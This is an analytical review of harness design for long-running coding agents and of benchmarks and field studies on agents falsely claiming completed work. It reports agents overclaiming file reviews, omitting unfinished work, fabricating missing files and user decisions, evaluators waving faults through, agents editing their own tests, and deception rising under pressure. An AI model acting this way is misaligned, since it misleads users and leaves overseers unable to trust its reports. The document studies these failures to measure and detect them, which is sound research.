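Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a later harness with three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator wrote the code in sprints, each covering one feature. An evaluator then tested the running application in a browser, as a user would, and also checked its database and APIs.

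Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. Rajasekaran calls this agreement a sprint contract. It turns the generator's self-set subgoal into a committed checkpoint, because the evaluator has to accept the condition before any coding starts.

Rajasekaran tested the harness against a single agent by asking both for a program for making retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its central feature was broken. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. In the harness, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The harness's program produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although his character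 sank into a platform it landed on and then reached a wall too high to jump.

The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The same money would have paid for about 20 attempts by the single agent. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing a playable game, there would be an 88% chance of getting at least one, and a person could find it by trying them all. Repeated attempts probably wouldn't have produced as many features as the harness, though, since its additional features came from the planner.

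### A condition that tracks the goal

The choice of condition matters. The broken game would have met a condition such as "the program has a level editor and a play mode", because the fault was in the hidden connection between the characters and the code that runs the game. The evaluator's criteria described behaviour that the evaluator could test by using the program, which is much closer to what a user wants.

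A written condition may also help before anyone checks it. In an earlier experiment on web design, Rajasekaran gave four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) to both the generator and the evaluator. Anthropic reports that even the first designs, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. This is some evidence that agents benefit from having a target, but it doesn't show that the target has to be binding, since the same advice in an ordinary prompt might have worked as well.

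The main objection is that somebody must write the condition before the work starts, when they know least about it. Rajasekaran kept the planner's specification general for this reason, fearing that a mistake in the technical details would spread through everything built on it. The sprint contracts supplied the details later, one feature at a time, when the earlier code already existed. The company in the payments example could likewise set the condition for the third subgoal only after the agent has found the callers. By then the agent may know that one caller reaches the old library through another program, and a search command chosen at the start of the evening would miss that caller.

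Even detailed criteria leave things out. The game maker gave no indication that users should create characters before building a level, and some of its more deeply nested features had bugs that the evaluator hadn't found. Criteria can also have unintended effects. When the design criteria included the phrase "museum quality", the designs began to look alike.

### A condition the agent can't loosen

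Anthropic's engineers tried to stop agents from weakening their own conditions. They stored the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than a list in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. AI Engineer (2026), in its notes on a conference talk about these harnesses, points out that JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits. The engineers also told the agents that it was "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025).

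Both measures depend on the model's cooperation. Giving the agent read-only access to the list and having a separate program mark features as passing would be a stronger protection. The precautions also don't show how often agents would have weakened their lists without them, so it is hard to say how much they improve reliability.

An agent that writes its own conditions can make them easy from the start, so it has no need to change them later. In the payments example, it could propose "update the main callers" as the condition for the third subgoal, and a lock on the file would only preserve the weak wording. The evaluator's review of each sprint contract is meant to prevent this. Rajasekaran doesn't give figures on how often the evaluator demanded stricter terms, so its effect on the contracts is unknown.

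Locking a condition can also do harm, because some changes are justified. Suppose the agent discovers that the new library cannot issue refunds. If the condition requires that none of the twelve programs mention the old library, the agent can pass only by breaking the refunds desk. A sensible rule is to allow changes that the user or the evaluator approves, and to keep the original condition in the log. Waiting for approval delays the work if the user is asleep, and an evaluator may approve changes too readily.

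### A judge other than the agent

Rajasekaran found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. The problem was worst in design, which has no equivalent of a software test, but agents sometimes also misjudged work they could have checked. The generator had instructions to evaluate each sprint before handing it over, but the evaluator still found bugs.

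The second agent, an evaluator that was also a Claude model, did not solve the problem at first. In early runs it would identify a real fault, then reason that the fault didn't matter and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds, he considered its grading reasonable. According to Anthropic, making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

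The evaluator worked after a person had corrected it repeatedly, so some of the credit for the results belongs to him. Adding a second agent with only a short instruction to check the work will probably help less.

Giving the judge something definite to test may also matter more than separating it from the worker. In the long projects that Anthropic ran before it added the feature list, when an agent declared a project finished too early, it was in a new session with no memory of doing the work. It was in effect judging somebody else's project, and it still reached the wrong conclusion because it went by how much seemed to be there. If the worker and the judge share a model, they may also misunderstand a requirement in the same way. Experiments on monitoring could test how independent an evaluator needs to be.

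### A consequence for failing

In the sprint harness, every criterion had a minimum score. If the work fell below any of them, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults to repair. Unlike a fine or a bad grade, a failed sprint takes nothing from the agent, so it has an effect only because the harness withholds the next step and sends the work back.

In a later run, Rajasekaran asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. The evaluator praised the design but reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, although the specification called for both. After another round of work, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The generator had handed over the program with these gaps. If the evaluator had only recorded its findings, the user would have received an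 unfinished program with an accurate list of its faults.

Attaching a consequence to a checkpoint also makes a bad condition more harmful. An agent that can't proceed until it passes will change its work to fit the test, as Liu and colleagues saw when models kept patching code to satisfy a faulty test they had written themselves. Repeated rejection can also lead the work in directions nobody asked for. In the design experiment, which ran for 5 to 15 rounds, the designs generally grew more complicated in response to criticism. Scores rose overall and then levelled off, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness should therefore keep earlier versions and limit the number of rounds. If the agent reaches the limit, a person can decide whether the work or the condition is at fault.

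### Context anxiety

Some checkpoints are meant to correct a weakness of a particular model. One such weakness is what the engineers call "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work early as the model nears what it takes to be the limit of its context window. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. In the payments example, an agent with this tendency might stop after nine callers and start its summary, even though it had room for the other three.

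Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction wasn't enough, because the tendency can persist when the same agent continues from its summary. The engineers instead used context resets, which end the session and start a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover of the current state and next steps. A reset works only if the handover contains everything the new agent needs, and it adds tokens, delay and complexity to every run.

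Working on one feature per session suits a harness like this, because a finished feature is a convenient place to hand over. Such breaks are less useful for a model that can keep working through a long session. With Opus 4.5 the early stopping largely disappeared, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the whole build in one session. Anthropic later called the resets "dead weight".

### When a better model makes a checkpoint unnecessary

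Rajasekaran removed the sprints too, along with their contracts, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The new model built the music program with this simpler harness in about four hours, at a cost of $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours, although the job was no longer divided into sprints.

Anthropic attributes the change to how close the tasks were to the limit of what each model could do reliably alone. Opus 4.5 was near its limit on these applications, so the evaluator caught serious problems throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the same work unaided, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on those parts but still helped on the harder ones.

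The arithmetic of retries leads to the same conclusion. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a 100-step task, with a check that catches 90% of errors and allows one retry. It also adds an agent that makes a tenth as many errors.

| Checks, each with one retry | Chance of success if 99% of steps are right | Chance of success if 99.9% of steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
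| One, at the end | 57% | 98% |
| After every 10 steps | 84% | 99% |
| After every step | 90% | 99% |

For the weaker agent, replacing a single final check with one after every ten steps raises the chance of success by 27 percentage points. For the stronger agent, the same change adds about one point, which may not justify nine more checks. But the benefit grows if users give the stronger agent longer tasks. Over 1,000 steps, it would succeed 37% of the time without checks, 58% with one at the end, and 90% with one after every ten steps.

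Rajasekaran's experience doesn't prove that sprints wouldn't have helped Opus 4.6. The model, application and prompts had all changed by the successful run, and he doesn't report a comparison run that built the music program with sprints. He had first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, which made the results worse without showing which parts mattered. He then removed one part at a time, which is a better method but still relies on his judgment of a few results.

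The simpler harness dropped the intermediate checkpoints but kept a final one that was committed to in advance. The planner wrote a specification before the building started, and the evaluator checked the finished program against it. The planner was still useful because without it the generator started coding straight away and built a program with fewer features. In later work with more capable models, Anthropic again used conditions set in advance. ZenML's *Asynchronous Agents and Long-Horizon Task Execution at Scale* describes a research task in which an agent had to train a small language model in under ten minutes of computing time. A separate verifier required exactly 20 rounds of experiments that met all the criteria. Such a rule stops an agent from giving up after the third round, though an agent could complete all 20 without finding a better method.

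### Binding deadlines in people

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people, whose plans often fail because they procrastinate. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, tested whether people would set themselves binding deadlines and whether doing so helped. Their first main study followed 99 professionals on a course that required three short papers. One class of 48 had fixed, evenly spaced deadlines. The 51 people in another class chose their own deadlines, announced them before the second lecture and could not change them. Each day of delay reduced a paper's grade by 1%.

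Students with perfect self-control would have chosen the last day for all three papers, since earlier dates brought no advantage, but only 27% did. On average, the first self-imposed deadline fell 42 days before the end of the course. The students who chose their own dates nevertheless got lower average grades than the class with fixed dates, both on the papers (85.7 compared with 88.8) and on a final project (77 compared with 86).

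The timing of the deadlines seemed to matter more than who set them. When Ariely and Wertenbroch looked only at people who had spaced their own deadlines evenly, the gap in grades shrank by 59% and was no longer statistically significant. That comparison has limits, because people who space their work evenly may be better organized to begin with, and a smaller group makes any difference harder to detect. Both classes also had binding deadlines, so the study can't show the effect of making deadlines binding.

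Their second study did include a group without intermediate deadlines. Sixty people proofread three dull texts, each with 100 planted errors, earning 10 cents per error found and losing $1 per day of delay. People given evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own, then those with a single deadline at the end. Taken at face value, this means self-imposed commitments help, but less than well-placed external ones.

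A larger repetition of the proofreading study, *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026), did not find this. It had 120 participants and doubled the payments and penalties. The type of deadline made no significant difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Depending on the measure, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 33% to 81% of the time.

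In the replication, 51 of the 120 participants never submitted the first text, whereas everyone in the 2002 study submitted all three. A 2024 preprint of the *Replication* also questions the original data. After controlling for deadline type, people who reported spending longer on a text had not found more errors, which is odd for proofreading. The replication can't rule out a modest effect, because its results varied much more than the original results used to set its sample size. Still, the 2002 result is now weak support for binding deadlines even in people.

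Some deadlines seem to hurt performance. The preprint cites an experiment by Bisin and Hyndman (2020) in which people did worse with strict deadlines that allowed no late or partial work. They put off starting, misjudged how hard the task was, and ran out of time.

Agents in Anthropic's harnesses stopped too soon rather than starting too late, and a deadline would not help with that and might encourage it. Committing to a poor forecast is also a danger for agents, whose forecasts of their own running time in AgentTime were typically off by a factor of nearly three or more. An agent can more safely commit to a condition, such as twelve working callers, than to a time when they will be ready.

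### The missing experiment

Anthropic's accounts come from engineers who were trying to build a working system. They adjusted prompts along the way, judged many results by eye, and described a few runs in detail. This approach works well for discovering how agents fail, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of one component.

Measurements of harnesses in general are scarce. Zaninotto (2026, *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*) reviewed 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on coding agents. Almost the only proper measurement he found was a comparison of eight harnesses that ran the same model on the same 25 tasks. Success rates ranged from 68% to 88%, but that range may be partly luck. If each harness tried each task once, the best and the worst were only five tasks apart, and the gap among eight equally good harnesses with independent results would typically be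 about six. Using the same tasks probably reduces the role of luck, but 25 tasks are too few to rank harnesses with confidence.

None of the agent experiments described so far isolates the effect of committing in advance. When Oota and colleagues enforced plans, they also changed the order in which the harness ran the work and what the model saw at each step. The reminders in Liu and colleagues' study repeated a plan without binding the agent to it. Anthropic's comparison of the full harness with a single agent changed the planning, testing and budget together.

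A direct test would give three groups of agents the same model, tasks, evaluator, number of retries and budget. The first group would receive a fixed list of conditions at the start. The second would receive the same list but could revise it, and the evaluator would judge them by the revised version. The third would work from the user's request alone and learn the conditions only when the evaluator applied them. Hidden tests would measure how many tasks each group actually completed. Comparing the fixed list with the revisable one would isolate the effect of commitment, while comparing the fixed list with no list would show the value of knowing the conditions beforehand.

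Such a test would be expensive on long jobs. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% takes nearly 390 runs in each group. At $124 per run, which is what the music program cost, three groups would cost about $144,000. Shorter tasks would be much cheaper, but a capable model may finish those reliably without checkpoints, which leaves little room for commitment to help.

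## Completion claims and unfinished work

Agents that leave part of a long job undone usually don't tell the user. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review folders of files. The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Another study found severe overselling only 1.8% of the time in ordinary coding sessions. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 80.4% covers only incomplete reviews and includes agents that just didn't mention the gap.

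### Reviews that agents could have finished

OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks. Each task gives the agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
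| Review of a company's infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning of a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup has been failing unnoticed for weeks |

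Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. All the tools worked and no files were missing. The largest folder filled about three quarters of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention unopened files left out information the user had asked for.

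A program used a lenient test to identify which files the agent had opened, based on the transcript. The researchers first listed every line of text that occurs in only one file in the folder. A file counts as opened if at least one of its listed lines appears in a tool result, whether the agent or a subagent made the call. One such line returned by a keyword search is enough, but a file name alone is not. By this test, agents opened every file in 32.1% of runs but saw every listed line in only 19.3%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the run still counts as complete. The results therefore leave out overclaims about files the agent only partly read.

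Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the reports from the 774 incomplete runs. It compared each report with the list of unopened files and classified it as an admission (the agent disclosed that it hadn't read everything), an omission or an overclaim. The researchers had it judge every run eight times, and it gave the same verdict each time for 91% of the runs. Most of the others were borderline between omission and overclaim. This repetition shows that random variation in the judge hardly changes the overall rates, but it can't reveal a bias that affects every verdict the same way.

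The table gives the number of runs of each kind, out of 100 for every model except Gemini. The last column counts omissions and overclaims together as misleading.

| Model | All files opened | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
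| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

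Overclaims made up 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and omissions 27.5%, for a total of 622 runs, or about 55% of all runs. Grok 4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of 100 runs and overclaimed in only 8, so counting only overclaims would make it look by far the most honest model. When Opus 5 hadn't opened everything, it always either disclosed the gap or denied it.

In these runs, claims to have read everything were more often false than true. There were 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones, because only 366 runs opened every file.

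In one extreme overclaim, Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. In another run, Opus 5 said it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. GPT-5.6 Terra's omission was subtler. It correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a module doesn't put its text in the agent's context, and the report didn't mention that the agent had never opened 85 of them.

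An agent doing a review may reasonably read only the riskiest files closely and search the rest for known problems, as long as it tells the user. In an honest run on the proofs, Opus 5 said it had read 74 line by line and that the main gap in its review was the 113 unread proofs in one folder.

### Defects in the unread files

An incomplete review might do little harm if the unopened files contained nothing important. The planted defects are a way to test this. The table shows the share of defects that the agent failed to mention in each type of report, pooled across models and tasks.

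| Type of run | Planted defects | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All files opened | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 650 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Whether an agent caught a defect depended largely on what it had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to recognize them had reached the agent's context, but only 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing. The overclaim makes the damage worse because the user has no reason to look for what the agent missed.

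The honest reports came with the most missed defects, partly because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where defects were also hard to find. The other rows mix tasks in different proportions too, so the ratio of 1.8 is only a rough guide to the effect of unread files. Admitting a gap doesn't improve the review, but it tells the user that someone still has to read the rest.

Agents can also miss a defect in a file they have read. In a smaller test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. In these runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Measuring file coverage can't catch this kind of false claim,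 because the agent did open the file.

### Giving part of the reading to subagents

Subagents seem well suited to large reviews because each can read part of the folder. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models in 600 runs with an instruction to use subagents and 600 with an instruction not to. Subagents raised average file coverage from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

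The researchers conclude that delegation didn't make reporting more honest, because the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The picture is better for users when the complete reviews are included:

| Outcome, as a share of all runs | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| All files opened | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Overclaim | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Omission | 11.5% | 14.2% |
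| Admission | 11.0% | 2.0% |

With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31% because fewer reviews were incomplete. But the incomplete reviews were less likely to include an honest statement of the gap. Only 12 of 195 did, compared with 66 of 342 without subagents. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since subagents probably finished the easier reviews and left a different set unfinished. Still, a user who requires subagents should expect a better review but will rarely be warned if it is incomplete.

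The wording of the request may matter as much as the subagents. In the main experiment, where the prompt let the model choose whether to delegate, Opus 5 never did, and it opened every file in 39 of 100 runs. In the delegation experiment, it again worked alone, but was told to carry out all of the work itself, and it opened every file in 72. Sonnet 5's count hardly changed (25 and 26). The study wasn't designed to make this comparison, but the difference for Opus 5 is too large to be chance. A plausible explanation is that it took "all of the work" literally.

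### How far the results apply

Five tasks are a small sample, however often agents repeat them. Smyth and colleagues also developed the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They chose large folders with defects spread over several files because simpler material didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 80% figure therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and the researchers warn against applying it to agentic work in general.

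The agents may also have recognized the test, although the neutral prompts were meant to make this less likely. If agents report more carefully when they suspect a test, the true rates would be higher than the measured ones.

### Tasks that can't be done as asked

The agent can finish its tasks in OverclaimBench. An earlier benchmark paper, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested eleven models on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, but arranged the environment so that the agent could not do what the user had asked. The honest response was to report the obstacle. GPT-5, one of the models under test, also served as the judge.

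| Obstacle | Counted as deceptive | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answering without mentioning that | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Using the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent has no tool to download the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
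| The file doesn't exist online | Not reporting that it is missing | About 60% | 0–83% |

In the two download tasks, some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that they had invented it. This happened 22% of the time when there was no download tool and about 45% of the time when the file didn't exist. One set of examples involved medical records.

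These rates are high partly because the instructions for many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to explain that a file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, the share of answers that hid the failure fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Developers often impose strict formats so that other software can read an agent's output, and a format with no field for "could not complete" may encourage the agent to hide failures.

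Asking for honesty also helped. Guo and colleagues told the same three models not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual promptly. On tasks with local files, the deceptive share fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2, and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The paper's abstract calls the reductions "limited", which understates them, because a user can easily add such an instruction and it removed between 40% and 61% of the deceptive cases. But a quarter to a half of the answers were still deceptive, so they still need to be checked.

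GPT-5 was the only model that never hid the fact that a file didn't exist. It often wrote a substitute file but labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training against deception. But GPT-5 still hid the problem 63% of the time when the reading tool was broken and 73% of the time when it had no download tool.

OverclaimBench gives another reason to doubt that such training carries over. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came after that training, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. An agent may learn to report a missing file without learning to report that it stopped after 75 of 100 files, when no error message prompts it to.

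### The effect of pressure and rewards

Real requests often come with a deadline or a reward attached, and these can make false reports much more common. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each. The neutral version is a routine request. The other adds an inducement of one of four kinds:

- **Pressure**, such as a warning that a missed deadline may lead to replacement.
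- **Incentive**, such as a ranking or a reward for good results.
- **Opportunity**, such as a review system that checks only whether the attachments are there.
- **Conflict**, such as a department's demand to keep a conclusion that new evidence contradicts.

The facts, files and tools are otherwise identical, and the agent can always act honestly, for example by pausing the work or passing it to a person. Some tasks include a tool that fails, always with a clear error message. A judge model then classified whether the agent had misrepresented the information it had. On a sample of 100 cases, the judge matched the combined verdict of human volunteers 97% of the time.

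The averages below are for nine models from 2025 and 2026.

| Type of task | Neutral version | Range across models | With an inducement | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 2–24% | 51% | 27–81% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 2–22% | 37% | 11–68% |
| Long-running work | 31% | 2–58% | 87% | 48–99.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to progress reports. In these tasks, new facts arrive during the work, and the agent has to go back and correct an earlier record or decision. Even without an inducement, the agent misrepresented the situation almost a third of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that code is less affected because tests expose false claims, whereas in a long process the evidence is scattered over many steps.

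The induced rates probably overstate the effect of an ordinary deadline. Some inducements, like the department's demand to preserve its conclusion, come close to an instruction to misreport, so an agent that complies is partly obeying its user. A further experiment with Opus 5 supports this reading. Its deception rate was 58.7% with an incentive alone but fell to 19.3% with all four inducements together, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Combining the inducements seems to have made the request look suspicious, so the subtler incentive alone may be more dangerous in practice.

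The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. In the neutral version of DecepEval's long-running tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported 1.5% of the time, while Opus 5 did so 58% of the time. In OverclaimBench's incomplete reviews, Sol misled the user 95% of the time and Opus 59%. The benchmarks differed in their harnesses as well as their tasks, since DecepEval used a common harness for all models. A company that chose an agent for its honesty score on one kind of work would have little assurance that it would be honest on another.

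### Judging claims by the outcome

OverclaimBench checks agents' reports against the transcript. Smyth and colleagues describe work by Advani (2026) that instead checks them against the final state of the environment, for example by looking for a flight reservation in the airline's database. Advani uses "false success" to mean a claim of completion that the final state contradicts, and finds such claims in agents' runs on existing benchmarks.

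Each approach catches false claims that the other misses. Suppose the payments agent had edited all twelve callers but left one broken. Its claim that they all now use the new library would match its edits but still be a false success. Reading changes nothing in the environment, so only the transcript could show that an agent opened just one of 240 proofs.

Research questions are harder to check either way, because an agent can reach an answer without verifying every part of it. If a user asks for a person who meets five conditions, the agent may confirm three of them, find a plausible name and stop. Ko and colleagues (2026) call this problem in search agents "illusory completion". Smyth and colleagues group their method with others that keep a ledger, in which each claim needs a supporting action or piece of evidence. In this example, the ledger would show no evidence for two of the conditions,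 so it can expose premature stopping even when the name is correct.

### Reports in ordinary coding sessions

All the studies so far used tasks designed by researchers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organization Transluce, looked at about 8,600 real sessions instead. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A judge model read each session and looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the transcript supports.

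| Source | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 1.8% applies only to SWE-chat, although the study's conclusion presents it as the rate for the whole collection. Across both sources, the figures would be about 22% for any overselling and 1% for severe cases. The results don't explain why the rate was six times as high in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. Differences in users, models and tasks could all have contributed.

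A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved them all as the user's decisions. In a mild case, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check at a glance.

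The study doesn't support comparisons between models, because developers gave them different work. Most of the SWE-chat sessions (3,741) used Opus 4.6, which oversold its work in 34.5% of them. Opus 4.7 did so in 17.4%, but that is only 8 of 46 sessions.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a different sign of trouble in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects: episodes in which the developer pushed back against something the agent had done. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work made up 22.58% of these episodes, not of all sessions.

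Tang and colleagues also found that false reports made up a growing share of the episodes while the overall rate of episodes fell. False reports may still have become less common. For instance, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 per 100 sessions and the share about false reports rose from 20% to 30%, episodes about false reports would drop from 20 to 15 per 100 sessions. Counting complaints also misses every false report that the developer believed, so the count would fall if agents' false claims became more convincing.

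### What the developers of the models report

Anthropic and OpenAI now look for false completion claims in their own models. Both publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in the company's tests, and Smyth and colleagues summarize several from 2026. Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them. That fits the delegation experiment, in which 5 of Opus 5's 6 incomplete reviews with subagents contained an overclaim.

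OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. The summary gives no rates for this behaviour from any of the cards, but it does show that the companies regard it as a problem in current models and that OpenAI has seen it outside purpose-built tests.

### Why 80% and 1.8% can both be right

The difference between the two headline figures comes from what each study counts and what it divides by. Here are the main rates again, with those details included:

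| What the study counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaims and omissions in OverclaimBench | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Overclaims and omissions in OverclaimBench | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Overclaims in OverclaimBench | All reviews | 35.9% |
| Any overselling in SWE-chat | All sessions | 34.7% |
| Severe overselling in SWE-chat | All sessions | 1.8% |

The 80.4% rate excludes agents that opened every file. Including them lowers the rate to 54.6%, and then excluding omissions lowers it further to 35.9%. The 1.8% rate includes only the worst cases. About 19 out of 20 sessions with overselling fell below the severity threshold, and including them raises the rate to 34.7%.

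The close match between 35.9% and 34.7% is partly a coincidence, because the two studies define a false report differently. The judge of the coding sessions also counted claims that an agent had no basis for, such as "the tests pass" when it had never run them. It flagged a session for a single misleading message, even if the agent later corrected it, and it could flag claims about side issues. OverclaimBench considers only the final report and only whether the agent opened the files. On the other hand, the Transluce study says its judges struggled to find omissions, because this requires checking the whole transcript for something that isn't there. In OverclaimBench, a program had already listed the unopened files, and omissions made up a third of the misleading reports.

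The work was different too. Sessions in SWE-chat contain about ten user prompts and 59 tool calls on average, so the user is often there to notice a problem and ask for more. Many requests are probably small enough for the agent to finish, so it has no unfinished work to hide. An OverclaimBench run starts with one request, covers at least 100 files and ends with a report that the user can't easily check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that he often gives agents large, difficult tasks that are hard to check and lets them run on their own for a long time. He expects that this makes overselling more common for him than for a typical user.

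The overnight move of the payments service is closer to Greenblatt's kind of work than to a typical coding session. A false claim would be easier to expose than in a file review, but only if someone ran tests and searched the code. A user who leaves such a job unattended should therefore expect a considerably higher rate of false "all twelve" claims than the 1.8%, although no study has measured the rate for such jobs.

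## Telling error, omission and concealment apart

An agent conceals unfinished work only if it has detected that the work is unfinished and words its report to keep the user from finding out. Most of the studies described so far test only whether the report misleads. OverclaimBench defines overclaims and omissions without reference to intent, so the reports it counts as misleading may include honest mistakes, careless summaries and deliberate concealment in unknown proportions.

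### Four conditions for concealment

For "the agent hid unfinished work" to be true, four conditions must hold. Each needs its own evidence.

| Condition | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The report misleads | A comparison of the report with the transcript or the finished work | Why it misleads |
| The contrary information was in the agent's context when it wrote the report | The exact text the model received, after any compaction | Whether the model made use of it |
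| The agent registered the information | Reasoning that mentions the gap, or an action that makes sense only in light of it | Whether the gap affected the wording |
| The agent worded the report so as to mislead | Reasoning that plans the wording, or reports that change with the incentive while the facts stay the same | Whether it would do so in other situations |

"Registered" means only that the information affected what the agent reasoned or did next. It doesn't imply that the agent is conscious of anything.

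In the payments example, the agent's claim about all twelve callers is misleading, and its context probably contained both the list of twelve and the edits to only nine. If its reasoning before the message reads "three callers left, but the hour is nearly up", it had noticed the gap. If the reasoning continues "I'll say all twelve so that the user doesn't ask", the wording was almost certainly meant to hide the gap. Without lines like these, the user has evidence of an overclaim but not of concealment.

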